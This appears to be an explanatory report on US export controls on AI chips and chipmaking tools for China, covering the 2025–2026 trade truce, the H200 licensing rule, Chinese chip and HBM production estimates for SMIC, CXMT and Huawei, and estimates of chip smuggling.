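China's strongest countermeasure was its control of rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric motors, missiles and many industrial machines. China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licenses for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. It also stopped Chinese companies from sending dual-use goods to 16 American organizations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). It put another 11 on its "unreliable entity list", which barred them from trading with China or making new investments there, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026).

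These measures had already helped Beijing regain access to chip design software by September, when BIS published the affiliates rule. Until then, the Entity List had covered a listed company but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries, unless BIS listed them too. The new rule automatically covered any company at least 50 percent owned by listed companies, directly or through intermediaries. Under the Federal Register notice, exporters had to add listed companies' stakes together, so the restrictions would apply to a business owned 30 percent by one listed company and 25 percent by another.

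The rule changed little for the most advanced AI chips, because sellers already needed a license for every buyer in China. It had more effect on ordinary equipment, parts and software that need a license only if the buyer is on the list.

Nine days later, Beijing announced controls that resembled the American ones. Certain foreign-made goods would need a Chinese license if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value, compared with the usual American limit of 25 percent. A $1,000 shipment of Japanese-made magnets could fall under Chinese law because it contained $1 of Chinese material. Beijing also planned to review rare earth exports for advanced chipmaking case by case. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff in response.

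Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025, and agreed to a truce. China suspended its October controls for a year. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for the same period and cut tariffs. China's April licensing system for rare earths stayed in place.

BIS did not mention the truce when it suspended the rule. It said it would continue to evaluate the security interests involved and estimated that companies would submit 245 fewer license applications during the year. It scheduled the rule to return automatically on November 10, 2026.

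### Two more summits and a two-month extension

Trump and Xi met again in Beijing in May 2026. They discussed AI but signed nothing on it, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). On September 24 Trump hosted Xi in Washington. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) reports that they made progress on trade and investment and launched an AI dialogue, but made no progress on the dispute over technology.

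The two governments extended the truce, which had been due to expire in November, to January 10, 2027, as The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) reports. They also agreed to lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods from each side. China's commerce ministry listed toys, medical devices and coal among these goods but did not mention chips, according to Xinhua's *Eighth round of China-U.S. economic and trade consultations yields positive consensus* (2026).

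Both sides had reasons to avoid a longer commitment. US officials complained that China was delivering too few rare earths (ChinaTechNews, *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to explore a larger deal but would not promise one by January (ChinaTechNews, *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026). On the Chinese side, observers quoted in the state-run Global Times listed advanced chips, export controls and rare earths among the unresolved "structural tensions" (Li, *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US*, 2026).

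BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspended the affiliates rule again, until January 10, 2027. China announced matching two-month extensions for the 16 organizations and the 11 on its other list. BIS again gave no reason, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the decision to the truce. The dates leave little doubt that they are connected, because the suspension of this security rule now expires on the same day as the US-China agreement, which includes Chinese purchases of soybeans.

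### The January 2026 rule

Trump made his H200 announcement five weeks after the Busan meeting, and BIS put it into effect in January 2026 (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). Sellers still need a license, but they can now get case-by-case review for restricted chips within a range BIS defined.

To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule names two examples, and manufacturers' specifications show how they fit:

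| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within the band? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The MI325X is less than 1 percent below the TPP limit. License applications for the B200, a chip from the Blackwell generation that followed the H200's, still face a presumption of denial. BIS's earlier thresholds for AI chips did not limit memory.

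The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule also limits volume by capping the total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau at 50 percent of the total TPP of that product shipped for use in the United States. If American customers had received two million H200s, China and Macau could receive up to one million.

The American total covers sales from the product's first commercial shipment to the date of the application. Nvidia can therefore count H200s it sold in the US in 2024, even if its American customers now buy Blackwell chips instead. Each product has its own cap, so sales of the MI325X don't count against the H200's limit. The cap blocks chips designed specially for China, because they have no American sales and their limit is therefore zero. But the cap doesn't depend on how much computing power China already has.

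Exporters must also certify that sales to China won't delay American orders or take foundry capacity from chips for American users. Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory must test the chips' performance. The laboratory may test a sample of its choosing rather than every chip. Testing should catch chips that are faster than the exporter declared, but it can't show where they will end up.

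For that, BIS relies on customer screening. An exporter has to:

- certify that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and that no prohibited organization will have remote access to them;
- describe the buyer's physical security and how it checks its own customers;
- list the cloud customers who will use the chips from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, or whose parent companies are based there.

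If the buyer rents out the chips, it may not transfer the weights of models trained on them to undisclosed users without BIS's permission. The Chinese buyer has to supply much of the information for the certifications. BIS says it will routinely check parts of them but has not said how.

### Can the government take a share?

The 15 percent arrangement for the H20 was legally doubtful. The Export Control Reform Act states that "no fee may be charged" in connection with a license application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exported cargo because it was a percentage of the cargo's value and so did not reflect what an exporter's use of the harbor cost the government. A percentage of chip sales likewise does not reflect the cost of any service the government provides to the exporter.

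The government's best defense of the payments is that Nvidia and AMD agreed to make them, so they would be neither a tax nor a fee. But only the government could grant the licenses, so the companies had little choice if they wanted to sell. They also had little reason to sue over an arrangement that reopened a market. Nvidia said in an August 2025 filing that the government had not published a regulation establishing the payment. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might examine whether the government has the authority to take such payments.

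For the H200, Trump used a tariff instead. His January 2026 proclamation imposed a 25 percent duty on certain advanced chips imported for customers outside the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Shipping H200s directly from Taiwan to China would avoid the duty, but case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States, so the chips must enter the country and incur the duty before going to China. The law firm Pillsbury describes the tariff and the review policy as fitting together.

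The tariff is easier to defend, because the Constitution allows taxes on imports and Section 232, the statute Trump used, lets the President adjust imports for national security. An opponent could still argue that a duty owed only because a chip is going abroad is in effect an export tax. It is also hard to see how importing an H200 threatens American security if the chip is on its way to China.

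### What the United States licensed and Beijing let in

License applications are normally confidential, but on November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish figures on AI chip licenses for China. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, or about a quarter, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS had not necessarily refused the rest.

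Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that Tencent was approved to buy 150,000 chips and Alibaba 75,000. If Tencent's chips were all H200s, they would be enough for five simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations each. Tencent, Alibaba and two other approved buyers, Baidu and BYD, are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. The department added some approved buyers to the list only after they had received clearance, which weakens the charge that BIS knowingly licensed them despite the designation.

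The pace of approvals also drew criticism. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler pressed his staff to speed up H200 licenses, according to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

But an American license did not guarantee entry to China. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found in July that deliveries were negligible even as the number of licensed buyers grew. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that Beijing admitted the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company reportedly had American permission to buy up to 100,000, but Beijing required them to keep most of the chips outside the mainland. In September, Stan still described the licensed chips as "not moving," probably because so few had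 arrived.

By November, several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. About 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval, according to two unnamed people cited in a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). US rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the waiting chips already count as being in China.

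Nvidia's accounts allow a partial check of that number. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At roughly $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. If 600,000 were in Hong Kong, Nvidia must have recorded most of the sales in other quarters or not recorded them yet. A 25 percent duty on the $2.4 billion would have raised $600 million for the government.

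On November 17, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. BIS had filed its new rule the day before, and Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned as chief executive the previous week. But Beijing's import limits alone could explain the halt.

Meanwhile, Chinese companies were buying large numbers of less powerful chips. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, with a combined list price of more than $35 billion.

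### Should the United States sell China its older chips?

Trump said the H200 policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers". Kessler argued that controls should change as technology does, so a chip once too advanced to sell need not stay that way. Huang made the commercial case most forcefully, calling it "a disservice to our country" to concede the Chinese market in an April podcast quoted by Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). On this view, each sale funds American research, keeps a Chinese developer writing software for Nvidia chips, and takes a customer from Huawei.

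Critics compare the H200 with the chips China can make rather than with Nvidia's newest product. Reuters notes that Chinese chips have yet to match some of its capabilities, particularly for training. So even an old chip adds to what a Chinese laboratory can do, and hundreds of thousands of them add a great deal. Mast also objected that Nvidia had proposed to sell through companies that might be fronts for smuggling.

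According to the Congressional Research Service, some former officials also worry about trading security decisions for revenue or trade concessions, and say that Washington used to reject Chinese attempts to negotiate on such terms. If Beijing can get controls loosened by withholding magnets, it has a reason to withhold them again. The administration could reply that it had to restore the supply because American factories and weapons makers needed the magnets. That argument supports suspending the affiliates rule better than it supports selling the H200, which Trump justified mainly on economic grounds.

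Beijing's conduct has weakened the argument about dependence. In July, The Information reported that Chinese officials would let companies buy a limited number of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, but wanted them to favor Chinese processors for running models. China would use American chips where its own were weakest and keep much of the remaining market for Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. Chinese companies wanted more H200s. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost over 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier.

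Licensed H200 sales have not caused the sudden jump in Chinese computing power that critics feared, mainly because Beijing kept most of the chips out. If Beijing starts letting them in, the chips stocked in Hong Kong could move to the mainland without any new sale by Nvidia. BIS would have to revoke or restrict the licenses to stop that.

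## How are chipmaking tools controlled, and what can China now make?

China must make its own chips to replace the American ones it cannot buy or will not let in. Its chipmakers depend on five foreign toolmakers: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. These companies hold 80 to 85 percent of the world market, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP that used sales data from all five. The United States restricts China's access to their most advanced machines, but Chinese factories can still buy many of the others.

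### How a factory builds a chip

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimeters across. Each layer requires several machines.

| Step | What the machine does | Main foreign makers | US limits on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposition | Coats the wafer with a thin film | Applied Materials, Lam, Tokyo Electron | Advanced types for all of China, others by buyer or use |
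| Lithography | Projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating | ASML | Best types for all of China, others by buyer or use |
| Etching | Removes the material that the pattern leaves exposed | Lam, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials | Advanced types for all of China, others by buyer or use |
| Inspection | Finds defects and checks that layers line up | KLA | Largely by buyer or use |

Lithography sets the size of the circuits. The finest pattern a machine can print in one exposure depends on its light and its lens:

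smallest half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance between the centers of adjacent lines. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k depends on the process but cannot go below 0.25. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers and have an aperture of 1.35, which they reach by putting water between the lens and the wafer. The smallest half-pitch they can print is therefore about 36 nanometers. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, and with an aperture of 0.33 they can print a half-pitch of about 10 nanometers.

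The finest wires in TSMC's 7-nanometer process repeat about every 40 nanometers, too close together for one DUV exposure. A fab can make them with multiple patterning. In one common version, it prints lines that repeat every 80 nanometers, coats them with a film, and etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of each line. It then removes the original lines, leaving two thin walls for each one, so the pattern repeats every 40 nanometers. Doing this again halves the spacing to 20 nanometers.

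Each repetition adds deposition, etching and inspection steps, so each wafer spends longer in the machines and defects become more likely. If each of 30 extra steps left 99 percent of the chips intact, only 74 percent would survive them all. TSMC made its first 7-nanometer chips this way in 2018, then switched to EUV for later generations. Chinese fabs have no EUV machines, because the Dutch government has not let ASML sell them any.

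### What the tool rules cover

BIS aims its tool controls at "advanced-node" chips, which it defines separately for logic, NAND flash and DRAM. Logic chips, which include AI processors, are covered if they belong to the 16- or 14-nanometer generation or anything finer. NAND flash, used for storage, is covered if it has 128 or more layers of memory cells. DRAM, the working memory that manufacturers stack to make HBM, was at first covered if it had a half-pitch of 18 nanometers or less. The Congressional Research Service notes that CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, reportedly recalculated its chips' features to fall outside that limit. In December 2024, BIS rewrote the DRAM definition to use memory cell size and how densely the chip stores data.

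Sellers need a license to send any Chinese buyer about three dozen types of tool that are useful only for advanced production. A much larger group of "node-agnostic" tools can make both old and new chips, and sellers need a license for these only if the buyer is on the Entity List or makes advanced chips.

Since October 2022, BIS has also required US citizens, permanent residents and American companies to get a license before supporting advanced chip production in China, even if they supply no American goods. This stops American toolmakers from servicing machines they have already installed in advanced fabs there.

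The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended these limits in December 2024. BIS added tools for making through-silicon vias, the vertical connections that join the layers of a high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stack. It also added tools that aren't specific to one process node, many of them chosen to make multiple patterning harder. It claimed jurisdiction over foreign-made tools that contain even one chip produced with American equipment. CSIS points out that this could cover every chipmaking tool in the world, including Chinese ones.

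BIS exempted tools shipped from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which had adopted similar controls on the most advanced types. It did not exempt tools shipped from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel.

### Where the tool controls leave gaps

Controls based on the buyer can fail, as ASML's NXT:1980i shows. This older DUV machine can print 7-nanometer chips with multiple patterning, yet most Chinese fabs are allowed to buy it because they say they make older chips. After the Netherlands stopped sales of ASML's better DUV models in late 2023, Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled in a year. Industry sources told CSIS that leading Chinese chipmakers have used shell companies and partner firms to get American equipment they could not have bought openly.

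Sales can also shift to companies that BIS has not listed yet. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to Chinese companies that were already restricted fell by about $900 million, but its sales to all those restricted as of February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee did not allege that any toolmaker broke the law.

Putting a company on the Entity List does not always stop sales to it. BIS listed SMIC, China's largest and most advanced foundry, in 2020, but applied a presumption of denial only to equipment "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometers and below. Two toolmakers applied for 262 licenses to supply SMIC and its affiliates from 2021 through 2024, and BIS approved 149 of them, probably for older types of equipment.

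ASML and Tokyo Electron can still service machines in Chinese fabs that American engineers are barred from helping. Some experts expect the machines would stop working within a year without this service. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* doubts this, because the companies' service engineers in China are mostly Chinese and could go to work for the fabs. Parts would be harder to replace than the engineers. DUV machines periodically need new lasers, which come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton, though a Beijing company, RSLaser, might be able to supply some. The MATCH Act would require allied governments to end the servicing or face American controls on their companies' tools. Congress had not passed it by late November, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026).

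The controls also have a gap for components, because China's own toolmakers need foreign parts. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of VAT Group, which makes critical parts for chipmaking tools in Switzerland, a country without matching controls.

China can also buy most of the machines that bond one finished die on top of another. Huawei plans to use this technique to fit more transistors into its Ascend AI processors, but not until 2030, according to the research group Epoch AI. Besi, a Dutch maker of such machines, made 45 percent of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 percent in the first half of the year.

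### Tools and memory bought ahead of the controls

Chinese customers paid the five toolmakers $38 billion in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. They bought 70 percent of the immersion DUV machines ASML sold that year, up from 26 percent in 2022. These figures come from the companies' accounts, so they are more reliable than most in this field, but they don't show how much of the equipment went into advanced production.

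American firms lost some of this business to foreign competitors. Between 2022 and 2024, the three American toolmakers' sales to companies already under US restrictions fell by 56 percent, to $786 million. ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled theirs, to $4.2 billion.

Advance notice made stockpiling easier. Patel and colleagues say that Japan and the Netherlands often take six months to match a new American control, or never match it, and that Chinese companies order years' worth of equipment in the meantime. CXMT stockpiled tools in 2024 because it expected to be added to the Entity List, but BIS had still not listed it in September 2025.

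The HBM control is an even clearer example. BIS announced it on December 2, 2024, after months of press reports, and gave companies until December 31 to comply. Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China that month. Patel and colleagues estimate that China bought 13 million stacks in total, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors.

### What SMIC and CXMT can make

Epoch AI reports that SMIC's most advanced process in mass production, called N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter. That is roughly the density of TSMC's 6-nanometer process and half that of the process TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a July teardown of a Huawei phone processor made with N+3, which confirmed the progress in density but showed that the chip was still much less energy-efficient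 than its foreign competitors. TrendForce (2025) had relayed a warning that multiple patterning would probably hurt yield and efficiency.

SMIC does not publish its yields, the share of dies on a wafer that work. JP Morgan estimated that an Ascend processor made at SMIC takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished chip, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Demand for SMIC's chips is strong, and *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports record quarterly revenue of $3.19 billion. However, SMIC credited the growth to supporting chips for AI systems, such as controllers, rather than to AI processors.

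CXMT has advanced quickly in ordinary DRAM. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that it began mass production on its fifth-generation platform in September 2026. HBM is harder to make, because the manufacturer has to thin the DRAM dies, drill thousands of connections through them and stack them without ruining any. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM is about two generations behind the best. CXMT was expected to devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier.

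China's requests in trade talks suggest that its leaders consider memory the tighter constraint. According to Patel and colleagues, Beijing asked Washington in 2025 to relax the HBM controls but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

### How many processors does Huawei make?

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. The lowest comes from the US government and the highest from analysts who model Huawei's supplies. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* summarizes a Bloomberg report on Huawei's plans that gives a figure in between.

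| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government, cited by the House Select Committee on the CCP | At most 200,000 | None | Official assessment |
| Bloomberg, via IEEE ComSoc | About 300,000 (910C only) | About 600,000 (910C only) | People familiar with Huawei's plans |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 with Chinese HBM alone | Model of die and memory supply |
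| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Model of each memory source |

The sources don't all count the same thing. The House committee describes the government's figure as chips Huawei was making "indigenously". The two models include processors made with the more than 2.9 million dies that Huawei got from TSMC through an intermediary. Some reports count dies rather than processors, and each 910C contains two dies.

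Patel and colleagues expected production to fall in 2026, while Epoch AI thinks it nearly doubles, but the two models agree about Chinese HBM. Epoch's total includes only 240,000 processors that use Chinese HBM. Another 430,000 use the remaining foreign stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM.

The other 750,000 are a new model, the Ascend 950PR, which probably uses a slower memory that CXMT can already make in large amounts. Patel and colleagues considered slower memory but thought it unsuitable for leading language models. The 950PR reads 1.6 terabytes a second from memory, half as much as the 910C. Running the 70-gigabyte model from the earlier example, it could write at most 23 tokens a second for a single user, compared with 57 for Nvidia's H20. Huawei designed it mainly for reading prompts, which depends less on memory speed. So Huawei increased its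 output, but half of its chips are poorly suited to writing answers.

### From wafers to finished processors

A rough calculation shows why these estimates are so uncertain. The Ascend 950 has two processor dies of about 400 square millimeters each, while the older 910C has two of about 665. If defects fall at random, the chance that a die has none is:

yield = e^(−defects per square millimeter × die area)

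Epoch AI supposes that 70 percent of the dies work for a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimeters. That implies about 0.26 defects per square centimeter. Applying the same rate to the larger dies, and assuming that packaging ruins a fifth of the processors, gives these results:

| | Ascend 950 | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dies on a wafer | 143 | 80 |
| Yield | 35% | 18% |
| Working dies | 51 | 14 |
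| Processors, at two dies each | 25 | 7 |
| Processors after packaging | 20 | 5.7 |

A wafer thus produces three and a half times as many 950s as 910Cs, which is probably why Huawei made the dies smaller. Real yields may be higher, because designers can often switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest.

Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. If a tenth of them went to the Ascend 950, Huawei would get about 1.1 million processors a year. That total assumes that 70 percent of the phone chips work. It would fall to about 400,000 if half of them worked and rise to 1.9 million if 85 percent did. Each of these totals would double if a fifth of the wafers went to the Ascend 950.

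Each 950DT, the version with HBM, needs four stacks of this memory. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets three quarters of CXMT's output. That would be enough for 375,000 processors, or 300,000 after packaging losses. Even with the lowest of the three yields, SMIC could make enough dies for all of them, so the main uncertainty for Huawei's better chip is how quickly CXMT's HBM production grows. Two assumptions about timing, including a five-month delay between starting a memory wafer and finishing a processor, cut Epoch's estimate of Huawei's output from Chinese HBM by three quarters.

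The 950PR needs no HBM, so the number Huawei can make depends on SMIC's wafer supply and yields. Huawei also has to compete for those wafers. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) consider the shortage of capacity a more immediate problem for China's chip industry than the quality of its designs. That shortage will matter more if Huawei makes more chips with slower memory.

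### Did the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

China was working to build its own chip industry well before 2022. A 2015 government roadmap called for Chinese immersion DUV machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. The Big Fund, the state's main chip investment fund, raised $52 billion in rounds in 2014 and 2019, and by one estimate direct state funding added $73 billion between 2014 and 2021. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 6 percent in 2020 to 14 percent in 2023.

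The effort grew afterwards. The Big Fund's third round, in 2024, raised at least $48 billion, nearly as much as the first two together. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024. Huawei also backs SiCarrier, a state-owned company that develops replacements for foreign tools.

Huawei's behavior is the best evidence that the controls caused some of this. Before 2020 TSMC made Huawei's processors, and Huawei turned to SMIC after BIS cut it off from TSMC. Oppo and Xiaomi, which BIS did not cut off, were still using TSMC for their phone processors in 2025. All three companies operate under the same industrial policy, so the policy alone cannot explain the difference. The shortage of Nvidia chips also gives Chinese AI developers a reason to write software for Huawei's chips, and their work helps Huawei find and fix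 weaknesses.

The controls' effect on the industry as a whole is much harder to isolate. BIS had already restricted Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020, so the years before 2022 are not a clean baseline. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the October 2022 rules, and the AI boom that followed would have increased Chinese spending on chips in any case. The Big Fund had also been raising money about every five years, so it would probably have raised a third round around 2024 without any controls, though perhaps a smaller one.

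Market share is also a misleading measure. If Chinese companies bought 900,000 foreign AI chips and 100,000 Chinese ones, the Chinese share would be 10 percent. If the foreign chips were then blocked, it would rise to 100 percent, even if Chinese factories made no more chips than before. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output in 2026 amounts to less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, measured in computing power, and attributes much of the gap to the controls on lithography and HBM. The controls may have made China try harder while leaving it with fewer advanced chips than it would otherwise have had.

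China's slow progress in lithography weakens the claim that export controls speed up self-sufficiency. China has never been able to buy an EUV machine, yet by October 2025 it had no commercially viable EUV or DUV machine of its own, only a DUV prototype that SMIC was reportedly testing. It has made more progress in etching and deposition, where it could still buy many foreign tools to use and study. ChinaTalk judges Chinese tools in those two areas to be at or near the level that advanced chips require. The comparison does not refute the claim, because lithography is also the hardest of these technologies to master.

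## How do Chinese companies still get restricted chips or the use of them?

Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Chinese developers want, so those developers keep looking for American chips. They have obtained these chips, or paid to use them, in four main ways.

| Route | Before November 19, 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling finished chips into China | Illegal | Illegal |
| Buying through a subsidiary outside China | License needed since November 2023 | License still needed |
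| Ordering chips from a foreign foundry through another company | License needed for chips above the limits and for chips made for Huawei | License still needed, with tighter checks on designers |
| Renting chips in a data center outside China | Generally lawful if the owner was not a Chinese company | License needed above a threshold |

### Smuggling through resellers

In most of the large smuggling cases, a little-known company outside China buys many more AI chips than its business seems to need, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). For example, OBON, a firm in Bangkok, reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro. Those servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. US prosecutors have charged one of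 Supermicro's co-founders with smuggling.

The chips can also pass through unlikely companies inside China. Chinese financing filings indicate that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor. The distributor had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

Other cases are tiny. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists a college student who moved six A100s. Selling restricted chips inside China doesn't break Chinese law, so brokers advertise them online. American newspapers found between 70 and 100 of these sellers in 2024, and one told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time.

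Demand for smuggled chips grew when Washington tightened the rules. In the three months after it restricted the H20 in April 2025, smugglers brought about $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China, according to a Financial Times investigation summarized in Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. The chips included the B200, which is far more powerful than the H20.

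### How large is the smuggling?

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so analysts start from what they can see and scale it up.

Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing in 2025 for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, multiplied the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sold in a year. For 2024 they assumed roughly 38 to 150 vendors and between 204 and 12,000 chips per vendor. Multiplying the geometric means of those ranges, about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips, gives about 118,000 chips. Their full model gave about 140,000, with a 90 percent range from 20,000 to 800,000. Sales per vendor are the weak point, because the top of that range is nearly 60 times the bottom and the evidence comes from reporters' conversations with a few dozen sellers.

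Epoch AI extended this method to 2025 and added a second one, which starts from chips that went missing outside China. Its researchers collected indictments and press investigations covering about 157,000 chips, with the computing power of 282,000 H100s. Some of those chips may never have reached China, and investigators have surely missed other shipments. If half arrived, and if the known cases make up a quarter of all smuggling, the total is:

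282,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 564,000 H100 equivalents

Epoch's more detailed version of this calculation has a median of about 530,000. Combining it with the vendor method gives 660,000 through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that investigators detect, and Epoch based its figure of 25 percent partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The simple calculation above would give 1.4 million at a detection rate of 10 percent and 176,000 at 80 percent. Nearly 90 percent of the computing power on Epoch's list of known cases comes from the Supermicro case and from Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents chips to Chinese customers. Nvidia has since said that it located "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips, though Epoch's model does allow for the possibility that none of those chips were smuggled.

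The highest estimate, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, is that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. The firm first published it in November, and *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) repeats it. SemiAnalysis compares the GPUs leaving the supply chain with those in known data centers outside China, and finds far too few data centers to account for the GPUs. It gives no range, and much of its data is private.

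The public part of its evidence comes from customs statistics. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that goes through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, but the servers coming through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, which is what an AI server costs.

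Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. At Grunewald's ratio of roughly 100 megawatts per $2.5 billion of servers, that comes to about 440 megawatts, less than a third of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate depends on data that outsiders cannot check. Licensed H200s could explain a little of the gap in the customs figures, since China would record them as Taiwanese too. But Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000, worth perhaps $1.2 billion, had reached the mainland by early November.

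China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* for Epoch AI.

SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.5 gigawatts has to be converted into a number of chips before it can be compared with the others. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* put it at up to 1.5 million GPUs, which implies one kilowatt each. Nvidia's server specifications imply about 1.3 kilowatts per H100 and 1.8 per B200, including each chip's share of the server's power use. At those rates, 1.5 gigawatts could power about 1.2 million H100s, or about 840,000 B200s with the computing power of 1.9 million H100s. Allowing for cooling would reduce both chip counts.

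| Estimate | Period | Original figure | H100 equivalents | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips (20,000–800,000) | About 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | Chips sold per vendor |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents (290,000–1.6 million) | Same | Share of smuggling detected |
| SemiAnalysis, in Nanos and colleagues | Up to November 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts | About 1.2–1.9 million | Missing chips went to China |

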